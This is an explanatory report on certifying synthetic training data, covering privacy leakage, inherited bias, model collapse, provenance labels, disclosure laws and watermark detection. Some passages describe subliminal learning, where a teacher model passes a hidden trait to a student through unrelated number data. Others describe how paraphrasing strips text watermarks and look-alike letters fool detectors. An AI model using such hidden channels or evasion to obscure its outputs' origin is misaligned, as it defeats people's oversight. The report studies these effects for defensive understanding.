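# What certifying synthetic training data does and does not guarantee

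## Synthetic training data and the ways it can go wrong

Synthetic data is produced by a model or a simulation rather than recorded from the world. Organisations use it when real data is scarce, expensive or hard to share lawfully. A bank can generate extra fraudulent transactions because genuine fraud is rare, and a hospital can give outside researchers artificial patient records instead of real ones. Developers of language models use enormous quantities of it as training text. Much of this data comes with a document, such as a privacy seal or a statement of origin, and a buyer may well take the document to mean that the data is safe to train on. Whether the buyer is right depends on how the data was produced and what was checked.

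*Toward Practical Anonymity* (Boudewijn, Coyle and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the standards arm of the engineering association IEEE, describes how synthetic data is typically used to protect privacy. Someone builds a statistical model of a sensitive dataset, for instance of how heart failure varies with demographic details, and uses it to generate new patients who show the same relationships. No synthetic patient corresponds to any particular real one, whereas each row of pseudonymised data still belongs to a real person whose name has been removed. The model that produces the data is called the generator, and the real data it was fitted to or shown are called the source records.

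### Three ways of making it

For tables of records, the usual method is to fit a generator to source records and then sample from it. The *Guide on Synthetic Data Generation* (2024) from PDPC, Singapore's data protection regulator, gives a simple example using heights and weights. The maker fits a curve relating weight to height, then uses it to calculate weights for new heights. The synthetic people follow the same trend as the real ones but generally have different measurements. Practical systems do this with dozens of columns at once. Castagno, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Translation readiness of model-based synthetic tabular data in healthcare*, reviewed 37 clinical studies and found that generative adversarial networks were the dominant method. In such a system, one neural network produces candidate records while another learns to tell them from real ones.

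With this method, the output's information about a particular group of patients comes mostly from the source records. If those records include too few patients of some type to learn from, the generator can't supply the missing information. *Next-generation synthetic trials in hematology with generative artificial intelligence* (2026) states, "Generative models cannot make up useful data from scratch." But if the maker starts with a language model that its developers pretrained on a huge body of text, and fine-tunes it (continues its training) on the source records, the output also draws on the pretraining text.

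A maker can also have a language model rewrite real records, one at a time. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes prompting a model to rewrite pages from CommonCrawl, a public archive of the web, in clear, Wikipedia-like English or as questions and answers. This method scales very well, and *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes FinePhrase, a rewritten dataset of 486 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The method doesn't involve training the generator on the source records, so it gives the generator no chance to memorise them. But each output is based on a particular real record. If a hospital had a model rewrite its discharge letters, the new letters would still describe actual patients' illnesses unless the prompt or a later filter removed those details.

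The maker can also supply no records and prompt a language model to write new material. According to *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026), the prompts usually specify the attributes, style and unusual cases the maker wants, and a common product is an instruction paired with a model answer. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, a guide written mostly at Google, list prompting a generic model among the methods that don't directly use real data. But a language model can write a plausible discharge letter only because its developers pretrained it on a great deal of human writing. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues also warn that generative models can memorise and reproduce details of their training data. So a claim that no real data was used is normally true only of the last step, generating the new text.

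The legal scholars Cofone, Strandburg and Tilmes (2026) add in *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* that the maker's assumptions matter at least as much as the records. They borrow an example from Michal Gal and Orla Lynskey, in which a programmer sets the top running speed of people in synthetic videos by drawing on people he has watched run. Assumptions can be accurate enough that no collected data is needed, as in a simulator of the board game Go, where the rules are known exactly, but nobody has such rules for who develops heart failure.

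### A hospital and its 10,000 patients

Suppose a hospital fits a generator to 10,000 patient records, then samples 10,000 synthetic records and releases them. A company with no access to the hospital's files trains a diagnostic model on the synthetic records. A model trained on synthetic data is called a student model, and the generator that produced the data is its teacher.

The sizes are realistic. Among the studies that Castagno and colleagues reviewed, one generated 38,183 synthetic patients from the same number of real people on a liver transplant waiting list, and another generated 4,892 records from 78 breast cancer patients. The arrangement is realistic too. PDPC describes a pharmaceutical company that wanted to look at heart data before paying for it. The Singapore research agency A\*STAR built a pipeline to make synthetic copies that could leave the regulated environment where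 the originals had to stay.

Four things can go wrong with the hospital's release, and they fall on different people.

Leakage exposes the 10,000 patients in the source records. A generator that fits those records too closely can emit near-copies of them, and an attacker can sometimes learn about a patient even when it doesn't. How much the attacker can learn depends on the threat model, which specifies who the attacker is, what they can see and what they want to learn. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a given person's record was among the source records, which is damaging in itself if every record came from, say, an HIV clinic. In attribute inference, the attacker uses known facts about a person to work out an unknown one. In reconstruction, the attacker recovers whole source records. ICO's *Synthetic data*, guidance from the British data protection regulator, explains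 that the more closely synthetic data mimics real data, the more useful it is and the likelier it is to reveal someone's information. The risk is also uneven, and Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026), in *Position*, explain that generators model common patterns well but have little to go on for rare ones, so unusual records stand out. The main formal defence is differential privacy, a mathematical limit, set by the parameters ε and δ, on how much one person's data can change what the hospital releases.

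Bias inherited from the hospital's records affects the company's future patients. If the hospital mostly treats the elderly, most of the synthetic records will be of elderly patients too, and the diagnostic model will have little data on the young. If its doctors have tended to miss heart disease in women, the synthetic records will contain the same missed diagnoses, and generating more of them won't help, because the labels are wrong. The ICO tells makers to expect inherited bias whenever they generate data from personal information. Correcting it requires assumptions from outside the records. Cofone and colleagues discuss Amazon's abandoned recruiting algorithm, which learned from past résumés to mark women down. To repair such data with synthetic résumés, someone has to decide what a successful female applicant would have looked like, and the résumés on file are a poor guide. Privacy techniques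 that limit leakage also tend to reduce accuracy most for groups with few records, so stronger privacy protection may mean worse care for the hospital's minority patients.

A generator can pass hidden traits to a model trained on its data. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) prompted a teacher model to favour owls, had it write nothing but sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a student on the sequences. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent, although the researchers had filtered the data and it contained no reference to owls. They call this transfer of a trait through data with no visible connection to it subliminal learning. It worked only when teacher and student had the same base model or closely matched ones. The risk is therefore lower for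 the hospital's data if its generator is a purpose-built model for tables and the company's diagnostic model is unrelated to it. The risk would be higher if the hospital had used a popular open language model to write clinical notes and the company then fine-tuned the same model on them. Researchers dispute how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on to a model and leaves the original weights unchanged.

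Degradation over generations harms whoever trains the next model. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines model collapse as the decline of generative models when developers train each new generation on more and more output from earlier ones. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) gives a more precise definition: a model has collapsed if its error is significantly larger than it would be after training on the same amount of naturally generated data. Collapse comes partly from sampling. Suppose one of the 10,000 patients has a rare condition and the generator reproduces that rate perfectly. A draw of 10,000 synthetic records will still contain no such patient about 37 percent of the time, and a second generator fitted only to that draw cannot learn the condition. One release used to train one model makes a short chain, but the chain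 becomes a loop if the company sells its model back to the hospital, the model's diagnoses enter the patient files, and the hospital fits next year's generator to those files. Nobody could have predicted this loop by inspecting the original 10,000 rows.

### Provenance records and certificates

A provenance record describes where a dataset came from, how its maker produced it and under what rights. A certificate is a statement, by the maker or an outside body, that a dataset, a model or a process meets stated criteria. One document can be both. For collected data, provenance has meant what *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth* (2025) calls a chain of custody back to the origin, which lets a reader trace a figure to the thing it measures. In the hospital's release, the chain leads back to a generator, and nobody can trace individual rows any further. Cofone and colleagues therefore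 treat the process that produced synthetic data as its provenance, and want makers to disclose the assumptions that went into that process.

These documents contain three kinds of statement, which are easiest to tell apart by asking what evidence would disprove each one.

Statements about origin and rights might say that a generator produced the records, that the hospital fitted it to its own patients' files, and that the company may use the records commercially. Logs, contracts and consent forms show whether such statements are true. They matter because, as *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026) points out, a generator conditioned on restricted data can carry the restrictions over into output that looks open. But these statements can all be true of a release that contains a near-copy of a patient's file.

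Statements about the process describe what the maker did, such as who had access to the source records, whether staff removed outliers first, and how they trained the generator. An auditor needs access to the organisation to check them. Europrivacy's *New European Data Protection Seal delivered to Aindo* describes a seal of this kind, which covers a start-up's processing activities in generating synthetic health data. A claim of differential privacy is also a statement about the process, because differential privacy is a property of the randomised procedure and nobody can confirm it by studying the 10,000 rows that came out. Unlike an audit of access controls, though, differential privacy limits how much any output of the procedure can reveal.

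A statement about a measured property gives the result of a test on the data. A common example is the similarity test, a pass-or-fail check that synthetic records are not too close to source records. Such results need a baseline because a synthetic record can match a real person whose record was never used, which is called a phantom disclosure. For example, a synthetic 70-year-old man with diabetes and high blood pressure will match some real patient whether or not the hospital used that patient's record. The hospital can estimate how often this happens by keeping a control group of real records, called a holdout, away from the generator. If synthetic records match the holdout as often as they match the source records, the matches are not evidence of leakage. Even a careful measurement applies only to the dataset and test used, and does not rule out attacks that nobody tried.

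If the hospital's 10,000 rows arrive labeled "certified synthetic", the label taken literally means only that a generator made them, which doesn't rule out any of the four risks. Boudewijn and colleagues write that it is almost certainly inaccurate to call data anonymous under existing privacy law simply because it is synthetic, and they know of no universal threshold for deciding when it is anonymous. If the certificate means more than that, the company has to find out which tests or procedures lie behind it, and it shouldn't assume that there were any. Of the 37 clinical studies in Castagno and colleagues' review, nine used a formal privacy model and six reported an explicit fairness evaluation. For models that will be used in patient care, *Clinical Communication Processing* reports that there is no agreement yet on what validation a synthetic dataset must pass, or on who should certify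 that it has passed.

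## What existing certificates and disclosure rules check

Issuers of certificates for synthetic data range from accredited auditors to a single engineer certifying his own product, and the laws that mention synthetic data vary just as widely. Most of these certificates and laws concern where the data came from or how the organisation behind it behaves, and very few involve testing the data.

### Origin and rights

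Fairly Trained is a non-profit that certifies generative AI companies for training only on data they had the right to use. For its *Licensed Model Certification*, every piece of a model's training data must be in the public domain worldwide, carry a suitable open licence, be owned outright by the developer, or be supplied under a contract for use as training data by someone with the necessary rights. The applicant also needs robust processes for checking its suppliers' rights and recording which data went into each training run.

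Any model that an applicant uses to generate synthetic data must meet the same requirements, so an applicant can't make scraped text compliant by having a chatbot rewrite it. Web pages that a language model has reworded would usually fail because the pages' owners never licensed them and because the model was itself trained on unlicensed text.

Fairly Trained's certification relies on limited evidence by design. The applicant sends a written submission, and Fairly Trained reviews it, may ask for more information, and re-evaluates the applicant every year. The smallest companies pay $150 to apply and $500 a year, while those with revenue above $10 million pay $500 to apply and $6,000 a year. The published process doesn't include a forensic examination of the training corpus, and it would be unrealistic to expect one at these prices.

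Even a completely honest submission has little bearing on the four risks, because owned or licensed data can leak, carry bias or pass on hidden traits as easily as any other data. The rule does require applicants to trace their generators back, and counting the generations of synthetic data behind a model would require the same information, but Fairly Trained uses it only to check rights.

The Data & Trust Alliance, a business consortium, designed a label for data suppliers to fill in as part of its *Data Provenance Standards* (2023). The label's eight fields are source, legal rights, privacy and protection, generation date, data type, generation method, intended use and restrictions, and lineage. Each dataset also gets a unique identifier. IBM, which tested the standards, found the method field especially useful because companies that aggregate data often leave out how they collected, generated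 or compiled it.

A conscientious hospital could name the type of generator under method, and list the patient files and the years they cover under lineage. If last year's files already contained diagnoses suggested by a model trained on synthetic data, it could note that under lineage too. But the standards specify only what to record. They don't provide an auditor to check the entries, and a supplier can fill in the privacy field without testing anything.

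The label also covers only a dataset as a whole, not its tables or rows, according to CMS Critic's *Can You Trust Your AI Data?*. In *OASIS to Advance Global Adoption of Data & Trust Alliance's Data Provenance Standards* (2025), the standards organisation OASIS Open announced a technical committee to build formal standards on version 1.0.0 of the Alliance's work, with backing from Cisco, IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Red Hat. The committee aims to make tagging consistent down to the level of databases, tables and columns, according to OASIS Open's *Call for Participation*. That would let a hospital mark its diagnosis column as sensitive, but it wouldn't tell a buyer that a particular row is a near-copy of a real patient's record.

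### Audits of the organisation

Data sellers often cite SOC 2 and ISO 27001, two security credentials that are not specific to synthetic data. For a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant examines a company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The security criteria always apply, and the company chooses whether to add availability, confidentiality, processing integrity or privacy. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certification body audits the organisation, issues a certificate that normally lasts three years, and checks again each year.

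If the hospital's data supplier holds these credentials, the 10,000 original files are probably safer from theft, because an outsider has examined who can open them and whether anyone would notice unauthorized access. But synthetic data can leak information through the file that the supplier releases on purpose, and access controls don't apply to that file. The processing integrity criteria may not catch this leakage either, because they concern whether a system works completely and accurately as intended, and a generator that faithfully reproduces the hospital's most unusual patient may be working as intended. PDPC refers makers to ISO 27001 for help with a risk management framework and separately tells them to test the synthetic data.

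The Europrivacy seal comes closer to the subject, since a maker of synthetic data holds one. Europrivacy reports that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, approved its criteria as an official seal under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). According to DLA Piper's *Europrivacy certification under GDPR* (2026), an impartial certification body examines whether selected processing activities have effective organisational controls in line with the GDPR. Europrivacy advertises that applicants can certify priority activities first and extend the seal to others later, so a reader has to check which activities a given certificate covers.

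The certification company DNV issued its first Europrivacy certificate to the start-up Aindo. The certificate runs from 22 July 2024 to 21 July 2027, according to its entry in the official registry, Europrivacy's *Détails du certificat*. The auditors reviewed documents, held interviews, carried out examinations and analysed samples of data or records. They concluded that the activities under review met the scheme's requirements for a processor, meaning a company that handles personal data on another organisation's behalf.

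Aindo installs its platform on the customer's own machines or cloud, and the customer is the controller, the party that decides why and how to use the personal data. If the hospital bought the software, Aindo's certificate wouldn't cover the hospital's decisions about which columns to include, whether to drop the one patient with a very rare disease, or whom to send the output to. The registry entry also doesn't list an attack on any generated dataset. Boudewijn and colleagues warn against assuming a generator that met privacy requirements on one dataset will meet them on another, and a certificate for a platform encourages that assumption.

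The entry's description of Aindo's product includes the claim that synthetic data "guarantee the protection of the personal data of the data subjects" because a model generates them artificially. But the summary of the auditors' findings covers only compliance with the scheme.

### A certificate a company issued to itself

Witness Data Factory sells synthetic medical datasets. Its data engineering lead, Hector Ortiz, signed the company's *Data Provenance and Compliance Certificate* (2026) on April 8. He is also the only user of the workstation that generates the data. The certificate's main promise is hard to reconcile with its own description of how the company makes the data.

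The company certifies that every dataset contains no protected health information (PHI, the US legal term for identifiable medical information) and is "not derived from, copied from, or traceable to any real patient". It rates the PHI risk of three of its five production stages as "ZERO": building statistical templates from medical knowledge, generating tables of patient data, and checking that the notes and tables agree. It rates the risk of writing the clinical notes as "MINIMAL", because the language models may memorise short phrases from their training data, and the risk left after the final scan for identifiers as "NEGLIGIBLE RESIDUAL". By these ratings the total risk isn't zero, though the certificate elsewhere promises "zero PHI exposure risk".

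The notes also make the claim "not derived from any real patient" hard to defend. The company fine-tunes its language models on MIMIC-IV, a research database of de-identified records from a Boston hospital, and on the i2b2 collections of de-identified clinical text. Both contain notes that clinicians wrote about real patients. US law doesn't count properly de-identified records as PHI, so "zero PHI" could still be true of data descended from them. The certificate's claim about real patients relies on counting de-identified datasets as a form of "aggregate medical knowledge", and its diagram for auditors omits them from the list of inputs.

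Ortiz's company states that it fine-tunes these models with differential privacy at ε = 8 and δ = 0.00001, and describes that ε as a commonly accepted threshold for strong privacy in medicine. Boudewijn and colleagues write that no specified maximum ε rules out disclosure risk. The company's ε applies only to the language models. Diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic records, generate the tables. The certificate gives no ε for them and doesn't identify their training data.

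Each batch comes with its own quality certificate. The sample certificate, for 50,000 cardiology records, lists a pattern search for the 18 identifiers named in US law, a machine-learning detector of personal information, and the removal of duplicated sentences. The company discarded 127 records as a result. Such scans are good at finding names and phone numbers, but they can't find a synthetic patient whose age, rare diagnosis and treatment dates all match one real person. PDPC states more generally that checking whether synthetic data contains personal data can't establish its re-identification risk. Witness Data Factory also states that it simulates membership inference attacks before release, but the sample certificate has no field for their results.

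The quality checks have a similar weakness. Three AI models label every record, and the company delivers only those with a consensus score of at least 0.97. This score measures consistency, so it won't catch a mistake that all three models learned from the same medical literature. Discarding the records they disagree about also probably removes some of the unusual patients a diagnostic model most needs in its training data. The evidence that the data is useful is stronger. A model trained on 10,000 synthetic notes had an F1 score of 0.89 at identifying clinical terms in real notes, compared with 0.91 for a model trained on real notes. (F1 combines how many of the terms a model finds with how many of its finds are correct.) On bias, the company reports balanced demographics and offers audit reports to enterprise clients, but its warranty section makes clients responsible for independent bias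 and fairness audits.

The warranty lasts for the lifetime of the dataset, on the grounds that synthetic data "does not degrade or expire". But PDPC tells makers that re-identification risk rises over time, as computing power grows and techniques for linking datasets improve. If PHI turns up, the warranty gives the client a new dataset or a refund but offers nothing to the patient.

No outside body had certified any of this when Ortiz signed. The company planned to obtain SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001 in the second half of 2026. These would cover its security but would not test its promise about real patients. Auditors who want to verify the certificate are told to contact the company, and the space for a digital signature holds a placeholder. The certificate ends with a prewritten reply for clients to give their auditors, which repeats the claim that the data does not derive from any real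 patient and describes the 25-page certificate as more than 60 pages long.

Unlike most of the other documents, it does name a source model. It lists LLaMA 3 among the open models used to generate the clinical notes, so a buyer planning to fine-tune LLaMA 3 on them can spot the risk of subliminal learning.

### Laws that require disclosure

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish documentation about their training data. According to *Civil Code section 3111* on Public.Law, the law covers systems released since January 1, 2022 and made available to Californians, whether or not users pay. Developers had to post the documentation by January 1, 2026, and must do so again before each new release or substantial modification. According to the legal publication Lawfare, the documentation must describe the data's sources, characteristics and rough size, and state whether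 it includes copyrighted material or personal information and whether the developer used synthetic data.

California's law requires little disclosure about synthetic data. A developer must disclose whether it used synthetic data generation and may explain why it needed to, but it doesn't have to name the generator or describe any test. FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* also defines the term narrowly, as a process that uses seed data to create artificial data with some of the seed data's statistical characteristics. That definition covers a generator fitted to patient records, but it fits less well when a developer prompts a language model to write examples without seed data. A developer could argue that such data falls outside the definition.

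The law probably wouldn't cover the hospital's release, because the hospital is supplying data rather than offering Californians a generative system. The company's diagnostic model isn't generative either, since it only classifies patients.

xAI has challenged AB 2013 in court. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* explains that the company argues the law forces it to disclose trade secrets and compels speech in violation of the US Constitution. On March 5, 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal declined to halt enforcement. Loring (2026), a lawyer, cautions that the judge found only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, not that the law is constitutional. xAI presented its appeal to the Ninth Circuit on November 18. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, found no published decision as of November 28, so the law remained enforceable.

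The EU's AI Act similarly requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. In the template's section on synthetic data, providers state whether they generated any for training, what kind, and with which models. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duty since August 2026.

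The European summary is the more useful of the two for a buyer worried about hidden traits or collapse. It names the generator, so the buyer can compare base models and look up the generator's own training data. Neither law requires anyone to examine the data.

### When the law treats synthetic data as anonymous

Data protection law applies to personal data, so a rule that classifies synthetic data as non-personal removes most of the legal pressure to check it for leakage. Utah comes close to this. In 2024 its legislature amended the state's consumer privacy act to include synthetic data in de-identified data, which the act doesn't treat as personal. The amendment defines synthetic data as data that algorithms or statistical models have generated and that contains no personal data.

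The last part of that definition excludes personal data, but a buyer would want to find out whether a dataset contains any. If one of the hospital's rows is a near-copy of a patient's file, the row arguably contains personal data and so isn't synthetic under Utah's definition. The definition includes no test for finding such rows, so in practice the maker decides whether to call the data synthetic.

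The European Data Protection Board took nearly the opposite position in its December 2024 Opinion 28/2024 on AI models trained on personal data. Regulators have to decide case by case whether such a model is anonymous. A model qualifies only if the likelihood of extracting people's data directly from it and the likelihood of obtaining that data through queries are both insignificant, taking into account all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. The opinion is about models, so it applies most directly to the hospital's generator. But the reasonable-means test comes from the GDPR's general account of anonymity, and a regulator would apply it to the 10,000 rows too. A maker who wants to call them anonymous in Europe therefore needs evidence about these particular rows and the people likely to attack them.

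Singapore's position lies between the two. In its guide, revised on July 20, 2026, PDPC treats fully synthetic data as generally not personal when the maker has built data protection into the process and has assessed the re-identification risk as low. PDPC sets out the maker's work in five steps: know the data, prepare it, generate the synthetic version, assess the re-identification risk, and manage the remaining risk. Preparation includes dropping unneeded columns, replacing direct identifiers and removing outliers that the purpose doesn't require. The maker assesses the risk by simulating attacks and, if it is too high, adds protection and generates the data again.

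PDPC's guide leaves the maker to decide what level of re-identification risk is too high. PDPC says no number is universally accepted, and notes that some organisations borrow 0.09, roughly a one in eleven chance of re-identification, from the European Medicines Agency's and Health Canada's rules for publishing clinical data. It warns that the risk calculation for de-identified records is very different from the one for synthetic data. A\*STAR contributed a sensible rule to the guide: the maker should choose the threshold before generating any data, because choosing it afterwards leaves a lot of room to justify the product. Another contributor, the government technology agency GovTech, adds that measures of distance between synthetic and real records can underestimate the risk and shouldn't be relied on alone.

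The PDPC handbook is the most demanding of these documents on leakage, but it is only advice. It covers the other risks much less. None of its five steps includes a fairness test. Its recommended fidelity checks measure how closely the synthetic data match the distributions and correlations in the source records, so a generator that perfectly reproduced the hospital's missed diagnoses in women would score well. The handbook is also written for tables, and PDPC advises makers of more complex data, such as clinical notes, to consider hiring experts.

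### No agreed standard

A certificate normally refers to a standard, but nobody has agreed on one for the privacy of synthetic data. Boudewijn and colleagues argue that a universal pass mark for risk is impossible, because the acceptable risk depends on how sensitive the data is and who can access it. Any single number would be too loose for some releases and needlessly strict for others. A hospital that keeps synthetic records on a locked-down research server can tolerate more risk in the records themselves than one that posts them online.

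The IEEE working group thinks a standard could settle definitions and methods, and its October 2025 white paper recommends that IEEE start a formal project to write one. The paper carries a notice that it is not an IEEE standard, so a vendor who claims to be certified against it would be claiming a certification that doesn't exist. As of August 2026, IEEE's page for the white paper listed no active standards projects for the working group.

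In the meantime, the paper suggests an inventory for each synthetic dataset, visible to every user, that records the source data, the technique and its settings, the intended use, and the period for which the data is considered useful. An expiry date is a good idea, and few of the other documents propose one. For makers who want unbiased output, the paper advises adjusting the source records first.

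The table sets the documents against the four risks. "Not covered" means that the document neither requires nor reports anything on the point.

| Document | Who checks, and how | Leakage | Inherited bias | Hidden traits | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly Trained | Non-profit reviews a written submission every year | Not covered | Not covered | Generator must meet the licensing rule; no test of traits | Not covered |
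| Data & Trust Alliance standards | Supplier fills in a label | Privacy field, but no test | Not covered | Method field can name the generator | Lineage field can show earlier synthetic data |
| SOC 2 and ISO 27001 | Outside auditor examines security controls | Theft of source records only | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Europrivacy certificate for Aindo | DNV examined documents, staff and samples | Aindo's handling of personal data; no attack on output listed | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
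| Witness Data Factory | The issuer itself | Identifier scans, and ε = 8 for the text models | Reports balanced demographics; leaves independent audits to clients | Names base models; no test | Not covered |
| California's AB 2013 | Developer publishes a summary | Whether training data includes personal information | Not covered | Whether synthetic data was used | Whether synthetic data was used |
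| EU training summary | Provider completes a template | No test of output | Not covered | Names the generator | Names the generator |
| Utah's privacy act | Nobody | Treats synthetic data as de-identified | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Opinion 28/2024 | National regulators, case by case | Likelihood of extraction must be insignificant | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| PDPC guide | Maker or its supplier simulates attacks | Tests of each dataset and periodic reviews | No fairness test | Not covered | Not covered |

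## Establishing that data came from a model, and which one

Nearly all the documents above depend on the maker telling the truth about where its data came from. A buyer can sometimes check, because the data's origin may leave evidence in the file, in the wording of the text, or in a model trained on the data. Each check supports a fairly narrow claim.

### Signed records

The best-known format for signed origin records is C2PA, an open standard from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Camera makers and photo-editing software use it to record where an image came from, and AI developers have adopted it too. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), Claude models attach a C2PA record to supported files they produce, such as PNG and JPEG images.

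Suppose the hospital signs its release of 10,000 synthetic records in a similar way. Its software runs the file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Changing one digit of one patient's blood pressure produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. The software then puts the hash in a statement such as "a generator produced this file on 3 March".

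The hospital also keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. The software uses the private key to compute a signature from the statement. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the statement, but can't use that key to forge a new one. An outside authority vouches that the keys belong to the hospital. The company that receives the file checks the signature, computes the file's hash, and compares it with the hash in the statement.

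If everything matches, the company knows that someone with the hospital's private key signed this exact statement about this exact file, but not that the statement is true. If an employee exported real patient records by mistake and labelled them synthetic, the signature would still verify. Witness Data Factory's certificate has a placeholder where a digital signature should go. A real signature would show that Witness Data Factory issued the certificate and that nobody had altered it since, but it wouldn't make the claim about real patients any more believable.

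Signatures are still useful because a reseller can't swap in a different file without breaking the match, and a maker who signed a false statement will find it hard to deny having made it. C2PA records can also refer to the records of earlier files, so a buyer can trace edits back through several suppliers until they reach one who didn't sign.

A buyer can infer very little from a missing record. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that converting, re-saving or screenshotting a file can strip its metadata. Even a valid record from Claude shows only that Claude processed the file, because people also use Claude to convert or translate material from other sources.

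### Watermarks in generated text

A watermark in generated text survives copying and pasting because it consists of the choice of words. A language model writes one token at a time, choosing among candidates with different probabilities. In 2023 John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland proposed a way to bias those choices. Before each token, the software uses the previous token and a secret key to select a fraction γ of the vocabulary as the "green list". It then raises the score of every green token by a fixed amount, so the model picks green tokens more often than it otherwise would.

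The list changes with the previous token, so readers notice nothing odd. Where only one continuation makes sense, the boost is too small to change the model's choice, so that part of the text carries almost no mark.

To test a document, the key holder rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens. Call the count g and the total number of tokens T. Text from someone without the key should land on the green list γT times on average, with a standard deviation of √(Tγ(1−γ)), just as a series of coin flips would. The test measures how far the actual count is above that average, in standard deviations:

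z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

If a green list covers half the vocabulary, an unmarked 200-token discharge letter would contain about 100 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. A letter with 130 green tokens has z = 30 / 7.1 ≈ 4.2. About one in 90,000 unmarked documents scores that high, so the result is convincing evidence about a single letter. But screening ten million unmarked web pages with the same cut-off would wrongly flag about 110 of them.

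Paraphrasing weakens the mark because the person or model doing it doesn't have the key, so each replacement word lands on the green list only by chance. If a paraphrase leaves 110 green tokens out of 200, the score falls to 1.4, which is unremarkable. But a 2,000-token document that is also 55 percent green scores about 4.5, so length can make up for a weaker mark. In a follow-up study, Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that detecting the watermark after strong paraphrasing by people took about 800 tokens on average, at a false-positive rate of one in 100,000. Anthropic acknowledges that a rewrite that replaces every word removes the watermark.

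Rewriting can remove a watermark, which is a serious limitation for training data because rewriting is a standard way of producing it. If a developer has one model rephrase marked text from another, the original mark may well disappear. If the rephrasing model has no watermark of its own, the result carries no reliable sign of either model.

Claude's watermark is a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. When several words would do equally well, an ordinary model picks one using a random number. SynthID-Text computes that number from the key and the few preceding words instead of boosting a list of words, so the choices still look random to anyone without the key. A tester with the key can check whether the words fit it. The mark is weak in short passages, in code, and in factual text where the wording is forced.

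Providers have a legal reason to adopt watermarks. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has required AI providers serving the EU market to mark generated content, with a transition period for older models. About 190 organisations have signed a code of practice on how to mark it. But each provider tests only for its own key, so the company in the hospital example couldn't run a general check on a folder of clinical notes. It would need each provider's help. Anthropic currently offers detection to groups such as regulators, journalists and researchers, and to selected enterprises that must check their own Claude outputs.

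If the hospital runs an open model on its own computers, it controls the software that chooses the words and can leave the watermark out. A purpose-built generator produced the hospital's table of 10,000 patients, which has no sentences in which to embed a text watermark.

### Traces in the student

*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) found that a student model fine-tuned on watermarked text picks up a slight preference for the token choices the watermark favors, which the paper calls radioactivity. The teacher's owner can then use the watermark key to test the student for this preference without seeing the student's training data.

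To run the test, the tester can have the student write text and score it as above. With access to the student's weights, the tester can instead feed the student watermarked text and look at which word it predicts next at each point. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) uses this second approach, which is more sensitive because it checks the student in the contexts where it would have learned the preference.

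The evidence can be very strong. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports that when 10 percent of a student's fine-tuning data was watermarked, a test with access to the weights gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰. (The p-value is the probability of a result at least that strong if the student had never trained on marked text.) Tests without access to the weights still reached 10⁻⁵ if at least 10 percent of the data was watermarked.

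The training method strongly affected how clear a trace the marked data left. In one comparison, fine-tuning the whole model gave a p-value of about 10⁻³², while training only a small add-on gave about 10⁻¹¹. More passes over the marked data also left a clearer trace. These results come from fine-tuning. The trace should be much fainter when marked text is a small part of a pretraining corpus of trillions of tokens, because its strength depends partly on the marked share.

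More recently, *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) found a teacher's mark in students that never saw the teacher's writing. The teacher only scored the students' answers, but its mark appeared in the form of those answers and in how the students solved problems. The mark remained detectable after further ordinary training, though a deliberate attempt to remove it weakened it. Marking seems to do little harm to the student's performance. *TextSeal* (2026) trained small students on a larger model's worked solutions and found large gains on school mathematics problems, which did not differ significantly between watermarked and unwatermarked solutions.

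A certificate might state that none of the training data came from a particular company's model. If that company watermarks its output, it can test the claim, and a strong positive result would be hard to explain any other way. A negative result is much weaker evidence, because the data might have come from an unmarked version of the model, or someone might have paraphrased it. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* found that unwatermarked output was difficult to trace in realistic conditions.

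### Detectors for unlabelled text

Without a signature or key, the remaining option is to look for statistical patterns in the text. Detectors do this with some success, but their published scores can be misleading.

Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, examined ten collections of scientific documents used to test detectors. In several of them, the human-written texts had kept the line breaks from the original PDFs, while the machine-written ones came as a single block. On three of the collections, a simple classifier using 27 superficial features beat every detector they tried. Re-wrapping the lines of machine-written abstracts, without changing a word, reversed 20 to 27 percent of one public detector's correct decisions.

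Deliberate evasion is harder to handle. A website that removes suspected machine-written reviews needs to keep false accusations rare, so it might use a strict setting that flags only one human text in a thousand. Some evaders confuse detectors by swapping in look-alike letters from other alphabets, and *NormDetect* (2026) shows that converting the letters back fixes this. Even after that conversion, a standard detector at the strict setting missed half of the machine text. Some of the attacks, including paraphrasing, left no characters to convert back.

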